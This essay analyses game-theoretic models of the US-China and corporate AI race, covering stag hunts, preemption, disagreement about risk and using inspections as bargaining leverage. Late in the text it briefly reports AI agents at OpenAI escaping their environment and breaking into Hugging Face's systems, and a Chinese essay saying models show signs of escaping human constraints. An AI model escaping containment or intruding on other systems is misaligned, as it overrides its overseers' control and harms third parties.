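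A worse disaster makes this region wider. The paper's formula for the width subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion holds for V_S − V_P, which grows from 25 to 250 in this example. With the extra damage, more of the races that governments would run anyway leave them worse off, but no one enters the race who would otherwise have stayed out.

Companies can fall into a similar trap. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, because the larger prize makes it more tempting to sacrifice safety for speed.

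Fear can even make a race faster. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70. By its own estimate, going first cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, a benefit Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 100, this is worth 10, or ten times the cost of deployment, so the government would rather deploy a worthless AI than let its rival go first. Each side may believe the other's AI is less safe, though they can't both be right. Tan sees the same reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have justified their companies' work.

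### Why a nuclear standoff is different

In *Strategic Preemption*, a nuclear standoff is the opposite case. A government considers a first strike, which has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons. If the strike fails, the enemy retaliates and causes damage D. If the government holds back, there is no war and it gets zero. The prize needed to justify a strike is then

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

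which rises with D. This is also the break-even formula for AI when the winner takes everything, so the same numbers again give 26.25 and 251.25. The only change is in what happens to a side that waits. The nuclear government stays at peace, whereas the AI government faces the same chance of disaster as before and has given up the prize.

Tan cites Powell's work on brinkmanship for this comparison, although a first strike starts a war on purpose. The comparison is still useful because giving way in a nuclear crisis also brings safety. Tan's governments would face as high a chance of disaster if they conceded as if they held out, so their critical risk is 100 per cent and they never have a reason to concede.

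### What if the rival might also wait?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that one government's waiting never lowers the danger. This is in tension with another part of the same model, where more time spent on safety research makes AI safer. If a given period of research makes the AI 80 per cent likely to be safe, twice as long makes it 96 per cent likely. Waiting would therefore help a great deal if both governments did it. It doesn't help in Tan's comparison because the rival deploys at once if the first government holds back. Tan defends this by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should treat the other's acceleration as the default.

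Suppose instead that the rival would also wait with probability q, and that both get zero if both wait. A government that holds back is then exposed to a disaster only if its rival goes ahead, and the threshold for deploying becomes

(I + q(1 − π)D) / π

This gives 1.25 when q is zero, as before. If D is 100, the threshold rises to 13.75 when the rival has a 50 per cent chance of waiting, and to 26.25 when the rival is certain to wait. Fear therefore matters again whenever the rival might wait, and even a small chance of this can raise the threshold substantially if the disaster is bad enough. With D at 1,000, a 10 per cent chance raises it to 26.25.

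The rival is making the same calculation, so q depends on what each side expects of the other. Take the AI worth 10, with D at 100. A government that could be sure of getting in first should deploy if it thinks its rival less than 35 per cent likely to wait, and should otherwise wait. (If a coin toss decided who led when both rushed, the cut-off would be 21 per cent.) Two governments that expect the worst of each other will both rush, and two that expect restraint will both wait. Neither pair would have a reason to change course. The value of the AI decides which kind of game they are playing:

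| Value of the AI when D is 100 | Best choice if the rival will deploy | Best choice if the rival will wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Wait | Wait | Nobody deploys |
| 1.25 to 26.25 | Deploy | Wait | Both wait or both rush, depending on what they expect |
| 26.25 to 51.25 | Deploy | Deploy | Both rush, though both would prefer that neither did |
| Above 51.25 | Deploy | Deploy | Both rush, and both prefer this to waiting |

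The third row is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The second row is a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to stop if it is sure the other will stop, and to race otherwise. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will stay.

The suicide region and the stag hunt cover the same range. If D rises to 1,000, the stag hunt extends to AI worth up to 251.25, so an AI worth 30 moves from the third row to the second. Tan takes the wider region as a sign that greater danger makes the race more wasteful, which is right if each government is sure that the other will deploy. But the wider region also means that two governments could agree to stop in more cases, and that neither would want to cheat if it trusted the other.

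A government with a long lead may be able to reduce the danger without its rival's help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a race between two countries in which the leader can pause for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses for the full 12 months to work on safety, and only slightly further, to 27 per cent, if both countries do.

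These figures assume that the danger is over once the first country gets through its period of rapid AI progress. If the follower still has to get through its own, pausing achieves very little. After a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent on the first assumption and 79 per cent on the second. The exact percentages matter less than the gap between them, which shows how much the risk depends on whether one safe AI would protect everyone from a later, unsafe one.

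Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm the race while the rival was far behind. But it would make the end more dangerous, much as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, because a rival that saw the leader about to finish would rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Before and after the race begins

The same disagreement appears within a single model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research institute. Despite the paper's title, the race it models is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. Each of two countries chooses a baseline speed or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which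 is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the added risk of disaster.

Against a rival that stays at baseline, accelerating adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the gain before subtracting c is 2. Each country expects 6 if both stay at baseline. When c is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7, so both accelerate and each expects only 5. When c is 3, a country that accelerates alone expects 5. Each country then does better by staying at baseline as long as the other does, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

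If the rival has already accelerated, c no longer affects a country's choice. With c at 1, the country gets 3 by staying at baseline and 5 by accelerating. With c at 3, it gets 1 and 3. Accelerating gains it 2 in both cases, because the danger lowers both payoffs equally. Abraham and colleagues' model thus contains Tan's cancellation effect, though it reaches a more hopeful conclusion. They ask what two countries would do before either has committed itself, while Tan asks what they would do afterwards. The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether the United States and China already take each other's acceleration for granted, and less on how much governments fear a catastrophe.

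Even after the race has begun, the cancellation is exact only because a second accelerating country adds no danger beyond what the first creates. Abraham and colleagues list this as a simplification that could change their results. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a country that slows down removes some of the danger even if its rival keeps racing, so fear of catastrophe gives it some reason to slow down.

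A second version of the RAND model lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The threat of endless racing can then sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, just as it sustains pacing between Fudenberg and Koh's firms. This works if AGI probably won't arrive for many rounds and if steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives the rivals a worse option, sabotage. It starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome.

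### How likely must disaster be?

An August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how much danger it would take to change the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. On this view, a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, and deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

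In the post's model, nothing changes if neither country builds superintelligence. A country that builds it alone either wins or loses control, and loss of control ruins both. If winning is worth W and doom is a loss of D, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D), which is the critical-risk formula with conceding worth zero. Above that threshold, a country that is sure its rival will pause should pause too. The threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have publicly put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more, so by the post's reasoning they should regard a mutual pause as stable.

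This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to *lose* the race, and the post concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but fear of losing still affects which outcome the two sides reach. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a country should pause once it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint in 2024, that it would be too easy to break out of any treaty on superintelligence, is a doubt about whether the rival would pause. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

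The ratio of doom to victory is also open to dispute. A commenter on the post pointed out that leaders might personally expect a successful superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. They would then value winning much more, which would raise the crossover and bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, instead questions whether the prize is worth racing for. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor, even though the companies behave as if they were in a race.

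### When fear is enough without trust

In a stag hunt, a state will pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. One recent model finds that a sufficiently frightened state would pause even if its rival kept racing. It builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which started this line of work by modelling teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. In the 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five if the teams know nothing about their own or each other's ability, ability varies over as wide a range as caution does, and each team sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If two teams are only half as hostile, they take every precaution.

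Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than the victory of a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the following results when luck plays a small part in who wins:

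- With C below about 1.6, both race whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world "preemption".
- With C between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. This is the world of "trust", or a stag hunt.
- With C above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, a world they call "safe harmony".

A fourth world, "subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The laggard is harder to restrain because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, while the frontrunner could gain only another 9 points by racing.

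Safe harmony is possible because pausing lowers the danger even when the rival doesn't pause. If two equal states both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and would then win safely, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12 per cent. A state that fears catastrophe enough will give up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by those 3 percentage points. In Tan's model, a state that paused while its rival raced would give up the prize without reducing the risk.

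But somebody still builds superintelligence when both states "pause", and each state is equally likely to be the one that does. That sounds more like slow, careful development than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues set out to defend. If nobody built superintelligence during a pause, and a state that raced alone was certain to win, even two states that trusted each other would stop only if C exceeded about 5.7. Safe harmony would disappear, because a state that paused alone would no longer prevent anything. Fear would then restrain a state only if it expected its rival to stop too.

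The 15 per cent is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. That survey shows widespread worry, but it doesn't produce a figure of 15 per cent for a state that races, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. They also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more costly, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government institutes for AI safety. These show concern, but none required a state to give up a chance of winning, so they give little indication of whether C is near the level at which states would pause.

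Close races look especially dangerous in most of these models, but an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two countries are, since by cooperating they could acquire the technology at about the same time and keep the balance of power. The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* partly support this. Equal states can sustain a joint pause once C passes 1.6, whereas a laggard facing that strong frontrunner won't join one until C reaches 3.6. Equal states therefore have more to gain from trusting each other, though they also do more damage if that trust fails.

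In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal *Just Security*, Martin and Kelly (2026) hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, this is true of the two countries together, but restraint is rational for either one alone only if it has good reason to expect the same from the other.

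### Telling these races apart from brinkmanship

In all three descriptions, two governments can keep racing even when they see that a disaster would ruin them both. The descriptions differ in how each government should react to its rival. A reputation for recklessness helps in brinkmanship, but in a preemptive race or a stag hunt it gives the other side a reason to hurry. In a stag hunt, it also destroys the trust both would need to stop. If Washington announced that it would race whatever the consequences, brinkmanship predicts that a less resolute China would back down, while the other two predict that China would speed up.

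The contests also end differently. Unless disaster comes first, brinkmanship ends when one side gives way. In a preemptive race, neither side gives way, and the faster one wins even if it is more frightened. A stag hunt can end with both sides stopping once each is confident enough that the other will stop, without either gaining anything from the other.

Unlike Schelling's threats, a preemptive race does not depend on anyone seeing the danger grow. A government trying to move first would rather hide its progress, because its rival might speed up if it knew.

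Offering the loser a larger share of the benefits would help in every case, so its success wouldn't show which description was right. It would make conceding less painful in brinkmanship and coming second less frightening in the other two. The share may have to be very large. Tan calculates that, with D at 100 and the other numbers as before, the follower must get 49 per cent before governments would wait until the two sides together could expect to gain from deployment. The alternative is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys AI without a safety certificate. Only the leader would pay this, so it wouldn't cancel out, but it would have to be twice the damage from the disaster to have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough money to match global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still make governments somewhat more careful.

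The evidence doesn't settle which description is best. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, as the cancellation effect predicts. But they would have done the same in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, or if their leaders didn't believe the warnings. Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause if every competitor joined, which is what someone in a stag hunt would say, but it is also easy to say when nobody expects the others to agree.

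A little more evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The experiment tested whether they responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for it or their position in the race. Falling behind drove them to unsafe choices. This result fits preemption, and also the laggard in the world of subversion, better than a contest decided by who can tolerate more risk. But the volunteers faced no real catastrophe, and fear of one might change how they behave.

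A limited AI disaster, such as a financial crash or a power failure in hospitals, would be a better test. Tan expects that such a disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards, for instance by sharing the prize. If each side also thinks the other is more careless, the saviour premium would rise and the race would speed up. But a disaster could make both governments wait if each sees some chance that the other will. Suppose the AI is worth 20 and each government thinks its rival has a 50% chance of waiting. With D at 100, the threshold is 13.75, so both deploy. If the disaster convinces them that D is 200, the threshold rises to 26.25, and both wait. The disaster might also make each government more confident that the other had been frightened into stopping, which would raise the threshold further.

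## What if rivals disagree about the danger?

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how large the hazard is. Cold War leaders didn't know how likely a crisis was to start a war, but neither side doubted that a nuclear war would be ruinous. The people who build and regulate frontier AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

The nearest nuclear precedent is the disagreement among physicists, before the first atomic test, over whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that Hans Bethe was convinced it could not happen, while Enrico Fermi joked that it would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about 10 per cent. Arthur Compton at first thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any such risk, but later settled on a limit of three in a million.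 Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers sometimes chose the wrong one, as when a hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the expected energy because they had misjudged one isotope in the fuel.

### Accepting a risk and not believing in it

A government may keep racing out of resolve, because it wants to win badly enough to accept the danger, or only because it doesn't think there is much danger.

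Suppose two sides each have a critical risk of 10 per cent. They study the same evidence about the next round of a contest, and one estimates a 2 per cent chance of disaster while the other estimates 12 per cent. The side with the higher estimate quits, and the other wins. Both would accept the same risk, but an onlooker who assumed that they saw the same danger would think the winner braver.

If every round looks equally dangerous, the sceptic would be willing at the outset to run five rounds, which it estimates carry a total risk of 9.6 per cent. If the worried side is right, the total risk is 47 per cent. A side that knew this and still planned to stay for five rounds would need a critical risk of at least 47 per cent. An outside observer therefore can't tell a cautious side that has misread the evidence from a well-informed side that is willing to take large risks. In Powell's models,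 rivals can't observe each other's resolve, and here they can't observe each other's estimate of the danger either.

Other behaviour might help to tell them apart. A gambler knowingly accepts the danger but still wants to reduce it, so it should be willing to pay for precautions that don't slow it down, while a sceptic has less reason to. New evidence of danger might also persuade a sceptic to stop, whereas a gambler has already taken the danger into account and is more likely to respond to a change in the rewards. Neither test is reliable. For example, a company might fund safety research mainly to reassure its customers.

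### Why low estimates win

When companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the winner is often the one that most overestimated how much oil was there. Similarly, in a contest over shared danger, the side that stays in longest is often the one that most underestimates the risk.

The bias grows with the number of competitors. If each developer is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one underestimates it is 75 per cent with two developers and 97 per cent with five. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

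A thoughtful sceptic would treat a rival's withdrawal as evidence of danger. If it gave the rival's estimate of 12 per cent the same weight as its own 2 per cent, it would raise its estimate to 7 per cent, which is still low enough for it to stay in the race. It would take four such rivals to raise the average to 10 per cent.

But a rival may also quit because it is losing, and one that is falling behind has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The Chinese experts who dismissed American calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold China back suspected this kind of self-interest. A company that stops its own work gives stronger evidence of its fears than one that only issues a warning.

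The sceptic may be right. If the risk really is 2 per cent, the worried side has given up the prize to avoid a danger it would have accepted had it known the true figure. A low estimate is an advantage in the contest whether or not it is accurate.

### What new evidence does

New evidence should eventually bring the two estimates together, but it can push them apart first. Suppose AI is either dangerous, in which case holding out carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, or safe, in which case it carries none. The sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, so its overall estimate of the risk is 2 per cent. The worried side thinks there is a 60 per cent chance, so its estimate is 12 per cent. Now suppose warning incidents occur, each three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

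| Incidents so far | Sceptic's estimate of disaster | Worried side's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 19.5% |

The first incident widens the gap from 10 percentage points to more than 11. After the second, the sceptic is indifferent between staying and quitting, and it quits only after the third. Waiting for the sceptic to learn is dangerous because any of these incidents might have been the disaster.

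A quiet period has the opposite effect. If a year without incidents is half as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, the worried side's original estimate falls from 12 per cent to 8.6 per cent, and that side rejoins the race.

All this assumes that both sides agree on what an incident means. A sceptic who thinks such failures are just as likely with safe AI will learn nothing from them, however many occur. AI researchers have little shared theory to settle the disagreement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design their successors.

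In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

### What researchers and company leaders believe

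Surveys of AI researchers give different impressions depending on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. Rendall and colleagues add that 40 per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

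In a larger survey, more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not their main concern. Both surveys can be right, since someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

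More recently, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 if businesses carried on as they were. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reproduces estimates of 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information. These harms include much more than loss of control. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is, because even a small chance of a terrible outcome could justify slowing down.

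Prominent people in AI disagree far more widely. The estimates that Scribner collected in September 2026 include about 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said 10 to 20 per cent in August, but called any such number a wild guess. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent. Part of the disagreement is over what "doom" means, since some people use it for extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

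These numbers don't measure how much risk the speakers are willing to accept, because most of the danger might remain even if their own companies stopped. Someone who thought stopping would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 20 to 19 per cent could carry on without being especially tolerant of risk.

Public estimates may also be lower than private ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. He also denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Also in September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a safety researcher at Anthropic gave that estimate for the next ten years.

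Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, also warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. "Meaningful" has no agreed size, so his warning can't be compared numerically with Musk's or Amodei's estimates.

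### What Washington and Beijing have said

American officials have said more about China than about the probability of disaster. Axios quoted the US Treasury's view in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Someone could believe this whether they thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

President Trump has sounded confident about staying in control. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from September in which he said that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. By November he was also saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). He made no estimate of the danger, but the day after meeting President Xi Jinping he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

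Chinese statements have changed more sharply. In September Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering" about human extinction. A Straits Times columnist thought Beijing was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). Yet the same month, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, in the Otago Daily Times, described preparations for the danger. Beijing would have little reason to prepare for a risk it thought was negligible.

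On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a much stronger warning under the name Qing Yuan. The essay, 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

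jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay wants AI to remain under human control but doesn't call for slower development, and it blames unnamed countries for damaging trust with export controls. It shows that people close to the Party now take the danger seriously enough to print, but it gives no probability and doesn't reveal how much risk Beijing would accept.

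Chinese companies may see things differently again. jacquesthibs has the impression that they increasingly expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. A company with that view would see less to gain from AI and less danger in it. Someone who expected superintelligence to bring world dominance, and was sure that people could control it, would have much more reason to race.

Each government must also guess what the other believes. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. He has heard people throughout the AI industry defend American strategy this way right after admitting they weren't experts on China. If they have misjudged Beijing, the two countries could race even though both would have been willing to stop.

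Rendall and colleagues discuss both reasons for holding out, fear of losing the race and disbelief in superintelligence. They warn that a race could lead to defeat by a rival, war or a loss of control. They quote Hendrycks and colleagues on officials who knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they fear coming second more. But Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, for lack of evidence and experience. Such officials would run the same risk without having decided to accept it. However, a government that doesn't expect its rival to build superintelligence has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

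The remedy depends on why officials race. Those who dismiss the danger need better evidence, while those who accept it need a reason to fear losing less, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits.

### When boldness brings no advantage

A side that tolerates more risk, or sees less of it, can outlast its rival if quitting brings safety. Polborn studies a contest in which quitting doesn't bring safety. Each player chooses, once and at the same time as the others, how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond a hidden threshold it causes a disaster for everyone. Whether the disaster happens depends only on the loosest player's choice. A disaster is worth −1 to each player, surviving but losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ between players.

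Polborn looks for a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each player makes a definite choice and none could do better by changing only its own. In every such equilibrium, all the players choose the same restrictions, even if they feel very differently about risk. If one player is stricter than another, it can loosen its restrictions to match without adding any danger, because the looser player has already set the level of danger. Matching improves its chance of winning, so even a very frightened player will do it.

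The shared restrictions must be loose enough that the player with the highest π isn't tempted to loosen its own further. That player is the first to be tempted, so if it is content to stay at a given level, everyone else is too. The loosest possible restrictions are also always an equilibrium, since a player that tightened its own would lose strength and gain no safety. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which players might naturally coordinate on.

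If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, and the safest equilibrium is below the maximum, its chance of disaster is

P = (N − 1)απ / [(N − 1)απ + N(N + π)]

where N is the number of players, π is the highest value that any of them puts on winning, and α measures how reliably the stronger technology wins. Take two players who value winning at 0.1, which gives each a critical risk of about 9 per cent. When α is 3, a player whose technology is 10 per cent stronger wins 57 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster is 6.7 per cent. When α is 30, the same lead wins 95 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster is 42 per cent. Both players now face far more danger than they would accept for certain victory, but neither can reduce it alone.

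Now suppose that α is 3 and one of the two players values winning at only 0.02. Two players this cautious would settle on a 1.5 per cent chance of disaster. When paired with the bolder player, the cautious one matches the bolder one's restrictions, and both face a 6.7 per cent chance, but each still wins half the time. The bolder player has made the contest more dangerous for both without improving its own chances of winning, which contradicts the idea that the more risk-tolerant side wins.

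This result depends on the assumptions that loosening is free and that a second reckless project adds no danger. Polborn notes that players who care much less about winning may hold back if a stronger technology costs money to develop. They might also hold back if their own project added to the danger. In either case, the bolder side would regain an advantage.

Polborn's players all agree on how dangerous the technology is, but the same reasoning works if they don't. Suppose two players value winning at 0.1, α is 3, and one sees only a sixth as much danger as the other, as when a sceptic puts it at 2 per cent and its rival at 12. The sceptic stops loosening restrictions at what it believes is a 6.7 per cent chance of disaster. The worried player thinks the same restrictions carry a 40 per cent chance but still matches them. The sceptic gains no advantage in this case either, but its estimate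 determines how much danger both players face.

Disagreement also complicates Polborn's surprising result that two players are more dangerous than a larger number, as long as none values winning more than it fears disaster. With more players, a small increase in one player's strength is less likely to put it ahead of all the others, so each gains less from taking more risk. In the example, going from two players to five cuts the chance of disaster from 6.7 per cent to 4.5. But if one of the newcomers sees only half as much danger as the others, the chance of disaster rises to 9 per cent by the others' estimate.

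## Can AI progress work as a threat in bargaining?

In Polborn's contest, a bold player can draw a cautious one into greater danger but gains nothing by doing so. To gain something, the bold player would have to offer to reduce the danger in exchange for a concession. A government could threaten to train more capable AI faster unless its rival signs an agreement, and promise to slow down if the rival signs. This would be compellence, with faster AI progress taking the place of the roulette wheel in Schelling's black box.

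### What the threat would need

A government that used AI progress as a threat would need to make a demand its rival could meet. The rival could open its data centres to inspectors or accept a limit on the size of training runs. It is very unlikely to agree to lose a race it thinks its survival depends on, and it can't promise to stop work it doesn't control.

The rival also has to see that the pace depends on its response. Companies routinely speed up for their own reasons, so the rival won't recognize a faster schedule as a threat unless the government has said in advance what would trigger it and what would prevent it. Speeding up in secret increases the danger without putting any pressure on the rival.

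The threat works only if the government can slow down once the rival gives way, and the rival expects it to. Otherwise the rival has no reason to give way, like Schelling's child, who had no reason to behave because Daddy was mad already. Both sides have to slow down, because most of the danger remains if only one stops.

The rival must also believe that AI could escape human control. A government that expects AI to stay under control will treat a faster pace as ordinary competition. It may still give way because it fears falling behind, but that pressure would work just as well if AI were safe.

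### A demand for inspections

Suppose one state, the challenger, threatens to speed up AI training unless its rival accepts mutual inspection. Each country's inspectors would visit the other's data centres to check that it was keeping to a slower pace. The challenger wants this, so it would lose nothing from inspection. The rival would have to expose military and commercial secrets, which it counts as a loss of 3. Both states count a catastrophe as a loss of 100.

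If the challenger speeds up alone, the rival falls behind and loses another 4. If the rival speeds up too, it keeps its place and breaks even on the extra spending. The table gives invented chances of catastrophe over one year and the rival's average losses.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Loss to a rival that believes these chances | Loss to a rival that sees a fifth of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
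| Nothing changes | 5% | 5 | 1 |
| The rival accepts inspection and both slow down | 3% | 6 | 3.6 |
| Only the challenger speeds up | 9% | 13 | 5.8 |
| Both speed up | 12% | 12 | 2.4 |

Without a threat, a rival that believes these chances turns inspection down, because it expects to lose 5 by carrying on and 6 by accepting. If the challenger speeds up, the rival's best reply is to speed up as well, but it then expects to lose 12, twice what it would have lost by accepting. So if the rival trusts the challenger to slow down in return, it should accept once it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that refusing will start a race. The threat then succeeds, and the chance of catastrophe is lower than if the challenger had made no threat.

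A rival that sees only a fifth of the danger would rather race, with a loss of 2.4, than accept inspection, with a loss of 3.6. If the challenger then carries out its threat, both speed up and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5 to 12 per cent. In this example, any rival that sees less than a third of the danger will respond to the threat by racing, so a challenger that misjudges its rival's beliefs can make everyone, including itself, less safe.

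The challenger faces the same catastrophe, so it has a reason not to carry out its threat. If faster progress brought it no benefit, it would lose 12 by racing and 5 by doing nothing, and the rival could safely ignore the threat. Let g be what the challenger would gain from faster progress over the year even if the rival kept up, for instance from new products or medicines. The challenger will carry out its threat only if g is more than 7.

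But if g is more than 9, the challenger would also rather race than keep the agreement, under which it expects to lose only 3. (If it cheated, the inspectors would notice and the rival would race too.) So g must be between 7 and 9 for the challenger to want both to race if the rival refuses and to slow down if the rival accepts, as it has said it will. The width of this range, 2, is how much better the agreement is for the challenger than doing nothing. If the challenger cared little about the agreement, the range of g in which it would both carry out its threat and keep its promise would be very narrow.

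Inspection is an unusually good demand because it helps make the challenger's promise to slow training credible. Once inspectors are in the challenger's data centres, the rival can find out whether training there has slowed. A demand that the rival buy fewer chips would give the rival no such check.

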